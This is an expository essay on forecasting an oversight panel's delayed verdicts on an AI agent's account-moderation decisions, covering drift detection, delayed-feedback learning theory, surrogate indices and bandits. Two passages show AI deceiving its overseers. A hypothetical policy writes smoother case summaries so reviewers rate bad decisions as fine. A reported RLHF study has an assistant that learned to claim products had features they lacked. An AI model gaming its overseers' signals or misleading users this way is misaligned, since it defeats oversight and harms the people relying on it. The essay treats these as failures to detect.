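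A predictor that has to give calibrated probabilities needs to adapt when the objection rate changes, even if the boundary between the classes does not move. By Bayes' rule, a rise in the objection rate from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds of an objection in every case by 2.67. A correct forecast of 20% therefore becomes 40%, and one of 50% becomes 73%. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, treat only concept drift as a reason to adapt a model, because the other two kinds of change leave the boundary where it was, but that test is not strict enough for calibrated forecasts.

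Label shift is at least easy to notice. Suppose the predictor flags 60% of the decisions that will draw an objection and 5% of the others. It flags 16% of all decisions when the objection rate is 20%, and 27% when the rate is 40%. With 1,000 decisions a day, the operator would notice the jump within a day and could calculate the new rate without any new verdicts. The calculation assumes nothing else has changed, but an influx of harmless but unusual accounts could also raise the number of flags.

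Concept drift leaves no such trace. The accounts look the same as before, so only the panel can reveal that its standard has changed, either by announcing a rule or through its verdicts. (The predictor's own use can also cause any of these shifts, for instance if scammers learn what the agent lets through.)

### Which standard to predict

Suppose that on 1 March the agent restores an account with one earlier warning, which the rules allow at the time. The panel bans such restorations on 1 April and reviews the case on 30 April. It will approve the decision if it applies the March rules, but object if it applies the April rules. In the second case, an accurate forecast on 1 March would have had to anticipate the ban.

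An operator should therefore ask the panel which rules it applies to old decisions. If the operator can choose, the rules in force on the date of the decision are a better target, because the agent could have followed them and a predictor can take them as input. Forecasting rule changes is a separate task with very little training data, since a panel may change an important rule only a few times a year. The operator may still want to know how the panel would judge the March decision now, because the account is still active. For that, it can run the predictor on the old case file with the new rules.

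If the panel applies the rules in force when it decides a case, its labels become hard to interpret. About 200 cases are pending when the rules change, and the panel would have objected to 120 of them under the old rules. It judges cases from the same week in March under the old rules if it decides them before the change and under the new rules if it decides them later. The operator needs to store the rule version with each verdict, or the predictor will learn a mixture of the two standards.

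The value of old verdicts depends on how many of them the change affects. If one account in ten has a single earlier warning, 365 of the past year's 3,650 verdicts might be different under the new rule, and the other 3,285 are as good as before. Giving old labels less weight, the common remedy, would discount all 3,650 equally. It would be better to set aside the 365 and ask the panel to judge some of them again under the new rule.

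Standards can also change gradually, for example as new members join the panel. Awad and Sengar divide the label's delay by the time the change takes. At a ratio of 0.25, the standard behind a label still largely applies when the label arrives. At 1, the arriving labels reflect a mixture of old and new standards, and at 2, the old standard is gone before its labels arrive. If the panel's standard changes over 240 days, objections that take 60 days have a ratio of 0.25. If it changes over 30 days, their ratio is 2, while approvals that take 10 days have a ratio of 0.33, so the operator would learn what the panel now approves well before learning what it now rejects.

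Awad and Sengar tested 15 learning methods on artificial streams of 100,000 cases, with one concept change halfway through. Predictions made when a case arrived got worse as the ratio rose. Most of this decline disappeared when they used the updated model to predict each waiting case again just before its label arrived. On real data, this helped where the stream was changing and made no difference where it was stable. An operator can do the same for its 200 pending cases with little compute, but the better forecast comes after the agent has acted, so it helps only if the agent can still reverse its decision.

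The study also warns against the popular remedy of repeating rare labels or generating artificial examples like them. Artificial objections modelled on old ones can reinforce an outdated standard. On the real datasets, adding them to repeated prediction produced a detectable benefit in only one configuration.

### How accuracy falls as labels get later

The most direct evidence on how much delay hurts performance under shift comes from image recognition. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fed models a long series of photographs in the order they were taken. At each step, the model labelled a new batch of 64 or 128 images, then received the correct labels for the batch from *d* steps earlier and trained on them. They compared delays of 0, 10, 50 and 100 steps on four datasets and gave every method the same amount of computation.

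In the largest dataset, CLOC, the model must guess which of 712 regions a photo comes from. Accuracy was 20.2% with no delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. About half of the loss came from the first 10 steps, and going from 50 to 100 lowered accuracy by only another 1.1 percentage points. Accuracy on the other datasets also fell with every increase in delay, but the pattern varied so much that Botos and colleagues consider the loss hard to estimate in advance.

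CLOC has 39 million photos from 2007 to 2014. If they were spread evenly over those years, 100 steps would cover only about a day, and places do not change that much in a day. Part of the drop probably occurs because images of the same category arrive in bursts, as Botos and colleagues mention. A model with immediate labels can then do well by repeating recent answers, which delayed labels prevent. An oversight predictor would suffer the same loss only if similar cases also came to the panel in bursts.

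Another dataset, Yearbook, is a better analogy for a changed standard. It contains portraits from American high school yearbooks between 1930 and 2013, and the model has to predict whether each student is male or female. Around 1970, many male students grew their hair long, so hair length, which had separated the two groups for decades, became unreliable. The model with immediate labels lost some accuracy and soon recovered. A delay of 10 steps, or about three years, made the drop larger, and longer delays also postponed the recovery. Over the whole series, the delays lowered accuracy by 5, 20.5 and 34 percentage points. Shift accounts for only part of the last loss, because with a 34-year delay the model had no labels for about the first third of the series.

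More computation did not close the gap. With a 100-step delay on CLOC, making more training updates per step barely changed final accuracy. On CGLM, a dataset of landmarks, extra updates kept helping, but the delayed models stayed behind those trained without a delay. Additional training makes a model fit the old labels more closely, and they describe an earlier mix of images.

Botos and colleagues tested 12 existing methods for learning from the newest images before their labels arrive. Some learn general visual features from unlabelled images, some train on the model's own guesses as if they were labels, and some adjust the model to each new batch just before it predicts. Apart from small gains on Yearbook, none beat ignoring the new images and training on the late labels. Adjusting the model to each batch nearly doubled the loss on CLOC at a delay of 10 steps.

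The team's own remedy uses the new images only to decide which old labels to train on:

1. The model predicts a label for each new image.
2. It searches its memory for old images whose true label matches that prediction.
3. Among these, it favours the ones whose features most resemble the new image.
4. It trains on this selection instead of on the most recently labelled batch.

The table shows how much of the lost accuracy this recovered. A figure above 100% means the method did better than the simple approach did without any delay.

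| Dataset | Task | Accuracy lost at 10 steps | Recovered at 10 steps | At 50 steps | At 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | Region where someone took a photo | 4.5 points | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| CGLM | Landmark in a photo | 7.8 points | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| FMoW | Type of land in a satellite image | 2.5 points | 140% | 67% | 45% |
| Yearbook | Male or female student | 5 points | 1% | 0% | 0% |

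Part of the benefit came from not training on the latest labels. On CGLM, even replacing the most recently labeled examples with randomly chosen older ones improved accuracy considerably, because the simple method had been overfitting to a mix of images that was already out of date.

An operator could copy this by training mainly on old reviewed cases that resemble this week's accounts. This should help when the mix of accounts changes but the kinds of account are familiar. It could hurt after a rule change, because the old cases most like the new ones were judged under the old rules. The failure on Yearbook fits this pattern. A model that mistakes a long-haired boy for a girl will select old portraits of girls to train on, which reinforces the mistake. But Botos and colleagues attribute the failure to the dataset being short and the task being hard for a model with no knowledge of fashion.

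### Why alarms fire late

An operator that cannot prevent the loss would still like to know when it is happening. Standard drift detectors track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when it climbs. When labels arrive late, that rate includes only the errors that the panel has already confirmed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this as a compounding problem because, while labels are missing, the evidence about a model gets older and drift makes it less relevant.

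Suppose the panel tightens its standard overnight and now objects to 40% of new decisions instead of 20%, with the same delays as before. After 30 days it will have finished about 149 of the 300 cases received since the change, with 123 approvals and 26 objections, an objection rate of 17%. An alarm set to go off above the usual 20% would not go off, although the true rate has doubled. The 17% should be compared with the rate among finished cases in an ordinary batch of the same age, which would be 7%.

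If the panel reports approvals, a drop in them gives an earlier warning. In an ordinary month it sends out 240 approvals, with a standard deviation of about 10. In the month after the change, it would send out about 199, a shortfall of four standard deviations. Objections would rise from 60 to about 73, an increase of less than two standard deviations that is easy to mistake for chance. An operator who sees approvals drop should check whether the panel is just working more slowly, which would reduce objections too.

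Error-based alarms can also go off when the predictor has not got worse. The predictor that flags 60% of the decisions that will draw an objection and wrongly flags 5% of the rest has an error rate of 12% when the panel objects to 20% of decisions and 19% when it objects to 40%. If the increase in objections comes from a scam campaign of a familiar type, the predictor still recognises both kinds of decision as well as it did before.

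Prati and Ribeiro de Faria therefore propose monitoring *recall*, the share of objections that the model flags, separately from *specificity*, the share of approvals that it does not flag. Label shift alone changes neither. Their monitor updates recall only when an objection comes in and specificity only when an approval does. In their tests, label shift caused additional false alarms in detectors based on the error rate but not in their monitor. They also found that a monitor that checks for change at every step needs a stricter threshold than a one-off test. They set theirs by simulation so that 5% of runs without a change would raise an alarm.

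Separating the two also removes part of the distortion from late objections. Recall is correct even when only a few objections have arrived, as long as those the predictor flagged arrive as quickly as those it missed. If obvious violations get faster verdicts, recall will look too high at first.

The monitor still has to wait for enough objections. If recall falls from 60% to 40%, the drop would be nearly three standard errors with 50 objections from after the change. The panel takes on 50 cases that will end in objections in 25 days, but on average it will not have delivered 50 of those objections until about day 65.

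Operators commonly use a fading memory, in which each verdict counts a little less every day. Prati and Ribeiro de Faria show that such an average lags a steady trend by roughly the trend's speed times the memory's length. If the objection rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day and the memory is 100 days, the estimate is about 10 points too low. A 50-day memory would halve this error but make the estimates noisier. If every verdict also takes 60 days to arrive, the estimate lags by another 6 points, which shortening the memory does not reduce.

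### Learning when no new verdicts come

Some methods try to track changes without any new labels. *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms* (Umer and Polikar, 2020) reviews several that start with a small labelled dataset and then receive only unlabelled cases. A typical one groups the labelled cases into clusters by similarity. It then clusters each new batch and gives each new cluster the label of the nearest cluster from the previous batch. If fraudulent accounts slowly switch from selling fake watches to selling fake phones, their cluster moves a little with each batch and keeps its label.

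These methods make demanding assumptions. SCARGC requires the number of classes to be known and each batch to overlap substantially with the one before. COMPOSE does not need the overlap if new cases are closer to the old cases of their own class than to those of any other. APT assumes that each group of cases drifts along a roughly straight path and keeps the same label.

That last assumption rules out a change in the panel's standard. If the panel starts to object to parody accounts that it used to approve, the cluster of parody accounts does not move, and the method will keep labelling it acceptable. The other methods would make the same mistake, because the unlabelled data has not changed. A predictor that can read the new rule may respond immediately, but only verdicts will show how the panel applies the rule to borderline cases.

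### What delay costs in theory

Experimental results depend on the dataset, so general guarantees are also useful. These are usually stated in terms of *regret*. Suppose a learner makes *n* predictions, one per round, and each has a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight from some fixed set. If regret grows more slowly than *n*, the average regret per round approaches zero. For example, a bound of √*n* guarantees a regret of at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

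When every outcome arrives *T* rounds late, one solution, from Weinberger and Ordentlich, is to run *T* + 1 separate copies of the learner in rotation. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) builds on this solution. With a delay of 99 rounds, the first copy predicts in rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on. The outcome of round 1 arrives at the end of round 100, before that copy predicts again, so each copy works as if there were no delay.

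If a learner without delay has a regret of at most *f*(*n*), each copy has a regret of at most *f*(*n*/(*T* + 1)), because it plays only that many rounds. The single best strategy for all rounds cannot beat the best strategy for each copy's own rounds, so the total regret is at most

(*T* + 1) × *f*(*n*/(*T* + 1)).

With *f*(*n*) = √*n*, *n* = 10,000 and *T* = 99, each of the 100 copies plays 100 rounds and has a regret of at most 10, so the bound on total regret rises from 100 to 1,000.

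Although each copy ignores 99% of the outcomes, no method can do fundamentally better against an adversary, who may choose the outcomes to make the learner fail. The adversary can keep the outcome the same throughout each block of 100 rounds and change it only between blocks. The learner finds out nothing about a block until the block is over, so it effectively makes 100 choices that each count 100 times, and its regret can reach 100 × √100 = 1,000.

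Joulani and colleagues extend the method to varying delays by starting a new copy whenever all existing copies are waiting for outcomes. The number of copies is one more than the largest number of outcomes missing at once. If each of the panel's 3,650 cases in a year is a round and the delay averages 20 days, or 200 rounds, their formula gives an average of at most about 300 copies. The formula requires delays that don't depend on the predictions.

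Delay adds much less regret when each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, because a late outcome is then as informative as a fresh one. The extra regret comes only from the rounds the learner plays before information starts to arrive. For two options, a delay of 99 rounds and a no-delay bound of 100, the result of Joulani and colleagues gives a regret of at most 199. Delay therefore multiplies regret in the worst case but only adds to it when the distribution stays the same. Joulani and colleagues proved this as an upper limit on regret. Matching lower limits against an adversary exist only when the learner eventually discovers how every option would have done. An oversight predictor does discover this, because a verdict determines the loss of any forecast it might have made.

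Regret against a single fixed strategy can also be misleading when standards change. Suppose the panel approves a type of account for 5,000 rounds and then objects to it for 5,000. The best fixed yes-or-no forecast is wrong half the time, so a predictor could make 5,000 mistakes and have no regret. *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization* (2024) uses a stricter measure, which compares the learner with the best choice in each round and is never smaller than ordinary regret. Under this measure, a delay of 99 rounds can add 100 mistakes to the regret after every unannounced change, because the learner makes 100 predictions before the first outcome under the new standard arrives. Ten such changes in 10,000 rounds would add 1,000 mistakes.

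More recently, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, use a single learner that updates whenever an outcome arrives. They prove that its regret is at most the sum of a learning term and a drift term. The learning term is the regret the learner would have had if it had made each prediction just before that prediction's outcome arrived. The drift term adds up how far the learner's predictions moved between making each prediction and receiving its outcome. This drift is the learner's own movement, which may or may not reflect a change in the world.

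If the predictor gave a case a 30% chance of objection in January, and the version in use just before the March verdict would have given it 45%, the drift term penalizes the 15-point difference. With squared error, the penalty is at most 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, because the error changes by at most twice as much as the forecast. A predictor that hardly changes keeps this term small, but it also learns slowly. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026) finds a similar trade-off when the learner is measured against a strategy that changes over time. There, the penalty for each movement of the learner grows with the number of missing outcomes.

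Ryabchenko and colleagues obtain a regret bound proportional to √*n* + √*D*, where *D* is the sum of all delays. For 10,000 rounds with a delay of 99 each, this is roughly 100 + 995, about the same as with 100 copies. The advantage appears when delays are uneven. If one case is stuck in review for all 10,000 rounds and the others have no delay, the formula gives about 200, whereas an older one based on the longest delay would give 10,000, which is no guarantee. An operator should therefore be able to keep learning from the other cases while one appeal remains unresolved. The method also doesn't need to know the delays in advance. Ryabchenko and colleagues leave open how to adapt the guarantee to losses that change over time, which would be necessary for an overseer whose standards change.

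### When one outcome settles many predictions

These guarantees become useless if delays keep growing. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied this case in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They wanted to learn from small computations how to predict the results of ones too large to run, so the wait for an answer grows with the size of the computation.

The central example uses fair coins. A forecaster makes one prediction about the first coin, ten about the second, 100 about the third and so on, and learns how each coin landed only after making all the predictions about it. The best possible forecast is always 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty has a squared error of 0 per prediction when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails, an average of 0.5.

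Suppose the first five coins land tails, tails, tails, heads, tails:

| Coin | Predictions it settles | Result | Total loss, always 50% | Total loss, gambler | One score per coin, always 50% | One score per coin, gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Tails | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | Tails | 2.75 | 11 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | Tails | 27.75 | 111 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 1,000 | Heads | 277.75 | 111 | 1.00 | 3 |
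| 5 | 10,000 | Tails | 2,777.75 | 10,111 | 1.25 | 4 |

After four coins, the gambler has been wrong three times but still has less than half the best forecaster's total loss. The latest coin always settles about nine tenths of all predictions so far, so the gambler will be ahead about half the time, however long the game lasts. If another gambler always forecasts tails, every forecaster will repeatedly fall far behind one of the two. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that even the best forecaster's average regret cannot go to zero in this setting.

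Giving later predictions less weight would fix this example but would fail if the number of predictions per coin grew faster. Garrabrant and colleagues instead score only predictions made after the previous scored one has been resolved. Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters by finding a prediction on which they clearly disagree, waiting for its outcome, scoring both, and only then looking for the next one. It follows the forecaster that does best in its least favourable comparison, with small adjustments that favour forecasters early in the list and require stronger results from late challengers. In the coin example, EvOp scores one prediction per coin, as in the last two columns, and the gambler soon falls behind.

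If one of the forecasters makes the best possible predictions on some series of questions, and all the answers eventually arrive, EvOp's predictions on that series become as good as that forecaster's. The guarantee does not cover a pool in which every forecaster is flawed, which is what an operator normally has. It also gives little idea of when the improvement will come, because EvOp has to wait repeatedly for a disagreement and then for its outcome, and each wait can be far longer than the last. The paper describes its own results this way: "To call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement." Even with one score per coin, the gambler has about a 5% chance of being ahead after ten coins, and ten coins settle more than a billion predictions.

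A review panel's delays will not grow forever, but a single ruling can settle thousands of cases. Suppose the panel must decide whether accounts that resell event tickets violate the rules. The agent makes 20 decisions a day that depend on the answer, and the ruling takes 60 days, so it settles 1,200 decisions at once. Predictor A gave each decision a 50% chance of objection, predictor B gave each one 95%, and the panel objects.

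Suppose the operator also has 600 verdicts on unrelated cases. Predictor A has an average squared error of 0.12 on these, while B's is 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. Over all 1,800 cases, A's total loss is 72 + 300 = 372 and B's is 150 + 3 = 153. B looks more than twice as good because it was right about one question, the ticket ruling. If that ruling counts once, the totals are about 72 and 150, and A is clearly better.

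Applying EvOp's rule literally would waste most of the panel's work. With an average delay of 20 days, an operator that waited for each verdict before choosing the next case to score would score about 18 cases a year out of 3,650. Most of the other cases are informative too, because the verdict on one account usually doesn't decide the verdict on another. The operator only needs to group cases that depend on the same ruling and give each group the weight of a single case, both when comparing predictors and when training them. It should still count all 1,200 accounts when it estimates how much harm a wrong forecast did.

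Grouping also shows how little evidence there is about how well a predictor forecasts policy. If the panel issues 12 such rulings a year, collecting 50 would take more than four years. Even if the predictor had given all 50 a 20% chance of going against the agent, the observed share that did would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. High accuracy on thousands of routine cases does not make up for the missing evidence, because a predictor can learn to apply existing rules without learning how the panel makes new ones.

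The operator can shorten the wait for an important ruling. Under a random audit, few ticket cases reach the panel, and each joins the normal queue. If the operator notices that many decisions depend on one open question, it can ask the panel to take a representative case first. If the panel ruled after 15 days instead of 60, 300 decisions would rest on a guess instead of 1,200.

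## Early signals that stand in for the verdict

Even a fast-tracked ruling takes days or weeks, but informative early signals often arrive before it. A user complains about a restored account, a junior reviewer adds a note to the file, or a staff member takes a first look and marks the decision fine or doubtful. One person spending 20 seconds on each of the agent's 1,000 daily decisions could rate them all this way in under six hours.

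Suppose the first-look reviewer reads a short summary that the agent writes for each case. Under the agent's current policy, the reviewer marks 200 of every 1,000 decisions doubtful and the other 800 fine. The panel would object to 140 of the doubtful decisions and 60 of the fine ones. Predicting an objection only for the decisions marked doubtful would be right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for always predicting approval.

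The rating is therefore a useful predictor while the policy stays the same. But the operator can judge a new policy by its ratings only if "fine" means the same for the new policy's decisions as it did for the old one's.

### What makes a signal a valid substitute

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for replacing a slow outcome in a medical trial, such as survival, with a faster one, such as tumour size. Among patients with the same fast outcome, the slow outcome must not depend on which treatment they received. For the agent, let *Y* be the verdict, *S* the early signal, *W* the policy that made the decision and *X* the features of the case that no policy can affect, such as the account's age. The condition is

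P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*).

In other words, the panel must object equally often to cases with the same rating and features, whichever policy decided them.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build on this condition to estimate the effect of a new policy before its outcomes are known:

1. From past cases with verdicts, estimate μ(*s*, *x*), the chance of an objection given signal *s* and features *x*. This is the *surrogate index*.
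2. Run the new policy briefly and record the signals it produces.
3. Give each new case its value of μ(*s*, *x*) in place of the missing verdict, and take the average.

The average equals the new policy's true objection rate under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing unrecorded influences both which policy handles a case and how the case turns out. Assigning cases to policies at random guarantees this.
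- **Surrogacy.** Prentice's condition holds.
- **Comparability.** The link between signal and verdict is the same in the new cases as in the past ones, and every combination of signal and features among the new cases also occurs among the past ones.

Comparability fails if the panel changes its standard, even if the ratings are as good as before. Until verdicts on the new policy arrive, the operator has only signals for it, so it cannot test surrogacy or comparability.

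The index averages predicted verdicts, which can give a different result from averaging the ratings. In a *surrogate paradox*, the signal improves while the outcome gets worse. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that Prentice's condition rules this out only if better signals always go with better outcomes. Suppose the reviewer scores decisions from 1 to 3, and the panel objects to 60% of those scored 1, 5% of those scored 2 and 20% of those scored 3, perhaps because some flawless summaries hide a problem. A policy that moves half of the 2s up to 3 raises the average score, but it also raises the objection rate among the decisions that previously scored 2 from 5% to 12.5%, an increase the index would predict correctly.

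The index is still wrong if something unrecorded affects both the signal and the verdict. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), surrogacy can then fail even when the policy influences the outcome only through the signal. Suppose famous accounts attract more complaints and stricter reviews, but the complaints don't influence the panel. If a new policy hides the complaint button, complaints fall and the index predicts fewer objections, although the panel objects as often as before. An account that still attracts five complaints is probably more famous than one that attracted five when the button was easy to find, so five complaints now go with a higher objection rate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for such unrecorded influences.

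### Two policies ranked the wrong way round

Suppose the operator tries two new policies. Under policy A, the agent makes the same decisions as before but writes smoother summaries, so half of the cases that used to look doubtful now look fine. Under policy B, the agent investigates more thoroughly before it decides and lists every remaining doubt in the summary. For each 1,000 decisions, the results are:

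| | Present policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked doubtful | 200 | 100 | 250 |
| Marked fine | 800 | 900 | 750 |
| Objections predicted by the index | 200 | 138 | 231 |
| Actual objections, doubtful cases | 140 (70%) | 70 (70%) | 90 (36%) |
| Actual objections, fine cases | 60 (7.5%) | 130 (14.4%) | 30 (4%) |
| Actual objections, total | 200 | 200 | 120 |

Policy A leaves the number of objections unchanged and policy B prevents 80 per 1,000 decisions, but the index ranks A above B. It multiplies the number of doubtful cases by 70% and the number of fine cases by 7.5%, which gives an estimated drop in objections of almost a third under A and an increase under B. The ranking is wrong because "doubtful" and "fine" mean something different under each policy. Under A, the whole error comes from the 900 cases marked fine, where the panel objects to 14.4% instead of 7.5%.

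The operator would also be too confident in the wrong answer. If it knew the rates of 70% and 7.5% exactly, its 95% confidence interval for policy A after one day would be 12.6% to 14.9%, but the true rate is 20%. The interval accounts for chance variation in the ratings but not for a possible change in what they mean.

Athey and colleagues recommend combining several signals. In their advertising example, clicks on an informative advertisement may predict purchases, but a misleading headline attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring how long people spend on the seller's site would probably reduce the error. In the account example, complaints from other users during the first week could help, since those users never see the agent's summary. A second rating based on the same summary would help much less, because smoother writing would probably mislead both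 reviewers.

### How well the index has worked

The strongest test in the paper by Athey and colleagues uses a Californian job training programme from the 1980s, whose organisers randomly assigned welfare recipients to training or a control group. The outcome was the share of quarters over the next nine years in which people had a job. The team hid this outcome for the 5,445 participants in Riverside and built an index from 13,725 people in three other locations. Its signals were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.

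In Riverside, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points. With six quarters of signals, the index estimated 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last for nine years gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains faded. With only one quarter of signals, the index estimated 1.1 points, so a very early signal can miss most of an effect.

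When the team checked the assumptions against the hidden data, it found no clear violation of surrogacy with six quarters of signals, but comparability failed. The employment rate in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimated effect could still be accurate because an error that is equal in the treatment and control groups cancels out when their results are subtracted. The same cancellation would help an operator compare two policies, but it wouldn't help one who needs to know whether a particular decision has a 10% or 20% chance of an objection.

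The good result also depended on assumptions that the early data alone could not support. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of signals were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

Companies have more experience with such predictions because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to predict 18-month revenue. After the first month, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform existing practice.

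*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time. An analysis of such tests, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), concludes that the benefit of running more experiments outweighs the harm from less reliable measurements, under assumptions it calls relatively reasonable.

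The exceptions are more worrying for oversight because they often involve the quality of content. When Facebook removed some quality signals, including clickbait penalties, from its ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. YouTube made the opposite change, ranking sensational videos lower, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. A review panel mostly judges this kind of quality, so the 95% agreement at Netflix probably overstates how often quick ratings would lead to the right decision.

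Workshop participants also found that a complicated index often predicted the outcome little better than a short-term version of it, such as using activity in the first week to predict activity after six months. An oversight panel's verdict has no short-term version because the panel delivers it all at once. The nearest equivalent would be a quick judgment by the same people using the same rules.

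### Predicting in two steps

So far, the signal has served to evaluate a policy. It can also help the predictor learn about new kinds of case. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, split the prediction into two parts. One model predicts the signal from the case and learns as soon as signals arrive. Another predicts the verdict from the signal and learns only when verdicts arrive. With *h* for the fast model and *g* for the slow one, the forecast is

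P(objection | case) = Σ *g*(objection | signal) × *h*(signal | case),

where the sum runs over the possible signals.

Suppose the agent handles 50 accounts of a new type on the first day. The reviewer marks 30 of them doubtful, so *h* gives a 60% chance of "doubtful" for this type. From past verdicts, *g* gives a 70% chance of an objection when an account is marked doubtful and 7.5% when it isn't. The day-one forecast is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 45%. A predictor that didn't use the ratings would have to wait for verdicts. With a random audit of 1%, only about 15 accounts of this type would reach the panel in the first month, and if the 45% is right, the panel would have objected to one or two of them by the end of that month.

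Two-step prediction reduces waiting because the operator learns only once how often the panel objects to doubtful cases, which is the slow part, and applies the result to every new type. In the theoretical analysis by Mann and colleagues, the regret of a predictor that ignores the signal can grow with the product of the delay and the number of distinct items, because the predictor has to wait for verdicts on each new item. With two-step prediction, regret grows with their sum. For a delay of 200 rounds and 50 types of account, the product is 10,000 and the sum is 250, before constants and logarithms.

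The guarantee assumes that the verdict depends on the case only through the signal. To relax this assumption, Mann and colleagues gave the slow model a correction that also depends on the case itself. If the panel objects to 90% of the doubtful accounts of the new type, the correction can raise the forecast for that type without changing it for others. It can learn this only from late verdicts, so the early forecast still relies on the assumption.

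A test of the idea used about 8,300 software projects on GitHub. The models had to predict whether a project would receive at least three updates over the next three weeks, and the early signal was the number of updates in the first week. After four and a half weeks, the test switched from quiet projects to busy ones. Both two-step models recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than a direct model. The version with the correction ended up more accurate than the one without, because the link between signal and outcome had also changed.

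A second test used 100 items from an online marketplace. The models predicted what customers would do with an item within seven days of acquiring it, using their behaviour after two days as the signal. When new items appeared every day, both two-step models beat the direct one. When the mix of items changed slowly, the direct model beat the simple two-step version and did about as well as the corrected one. The two-step approach is therefore most useful when new kinds of case keep appearing, and an operator should include the correction.

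### Choosing actions before the results are in

Choosing what to do is harder than predicting verdicts on incoming cases, because an agent that acts sees the consequences of only the action it took. For example, if it restores an account with limits, it doesn't see what would have happened if it had restored the account fully or asked the holder for more information. Researchers call this kind of choice a *bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

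Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, study a bandit problem in which each action immediately produces a signal and the reward comes later. The signals an action tends to produce can change suddenly, but the average reward for each signal stays fixed. Their algorithm therefore uses recent data to estimate how likely each action is to produce each signal, and the entire history to estimate the average reward for each signal. It then chooses the action with the highest plausible reward, which leads it to try actions for which it has little data.

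A learner that uses the early signals has to wait out the delay only once, whereas one that ignores them has to wait again after every change.

The simulations ran for 8,000 rounds with four actions and three signals, and a change occurred every 2,000 rounds. The delays tested were 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. The new algorithm beat standard ones that ignored the signals. At long delays, a standard algorithm performed poorly even when it was given the exact time of each change.

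Vernade and colleagues also tested what happens when the signal does not fully determine the reward. In one setting without delays or changes, two actions had average rewards of 0.70 and 0.42 when the signal was informative. In the other rounds, the signal was random and the rewards averaged 0.1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second. When 10% of rounds had random signals, the first action was still better overall and the algorithm learned to choose it. At 30%, the second action was better, averaging 0.56 against 0.52, but the algorithm still favored the first. A standard algorithm that waited for the rewards learned to choose the second, so using signals can be worse than ignoring them even when they are informative 70% of the time.

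*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), more recent work at the audio streaming company Spotify, drops the assumption that one signal contains everything relevant. The goal was to recommend new podcasts that listeners would return to over 60 days. If the system waited 60 days to evaluate a new show, the show would be old before the system learned anything. The model starts with the listening patterns of earlier shows and updates its estimate for a new show, and the uncertainty of that estimate, every day. The system recommends each show with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best, so it still sometimes recommends shows whose estimates are uncertain.

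The team fitted the model to 200 shows from late 2021 and checked it on 200 from early 2022, using 8.77 million listening records in total. After 10 days, the model predicted 60-day listening fairly accurately. Zhang and colleagues also derived a limit on regret that shrinks as early data become more informative. If the early data cut the variance of a show's estimated quality by three quarters, the limit is halved. In a live experiment, a recommender that used the early data performed significantly better than one that did not, and Spotify now uses the approach in its main product.

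Podcast listening is an unusually easy case because the first 10 days of listening count towards the 60-day total. A first-look rating, by contrast, is not part of the panel's verdict, and the panel can overrule it completely. The uncertainty estimate is the most useful part of the method for oversight, because it prevents the system from treating a promising first week as a final result.

### Ratings given with hindsight

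AI developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters usually judge quickly, before seeing what happens when someone follows the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what changes if raters see the consequences first.

The main test used a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses one of three options or buys nothing. The assistant can see all the specifications, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option.

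The team trained two versions of the assistant on ratings by a larger language model that played the customer. For one version, the simulated customer rated the conversation immediately. For the other, the customer rated it only after choosing a product and learning from a simulation whether the product had the feature, a method called hindsight simulation. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customer's actual score fell below zero, and the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction and the actual score rose together.

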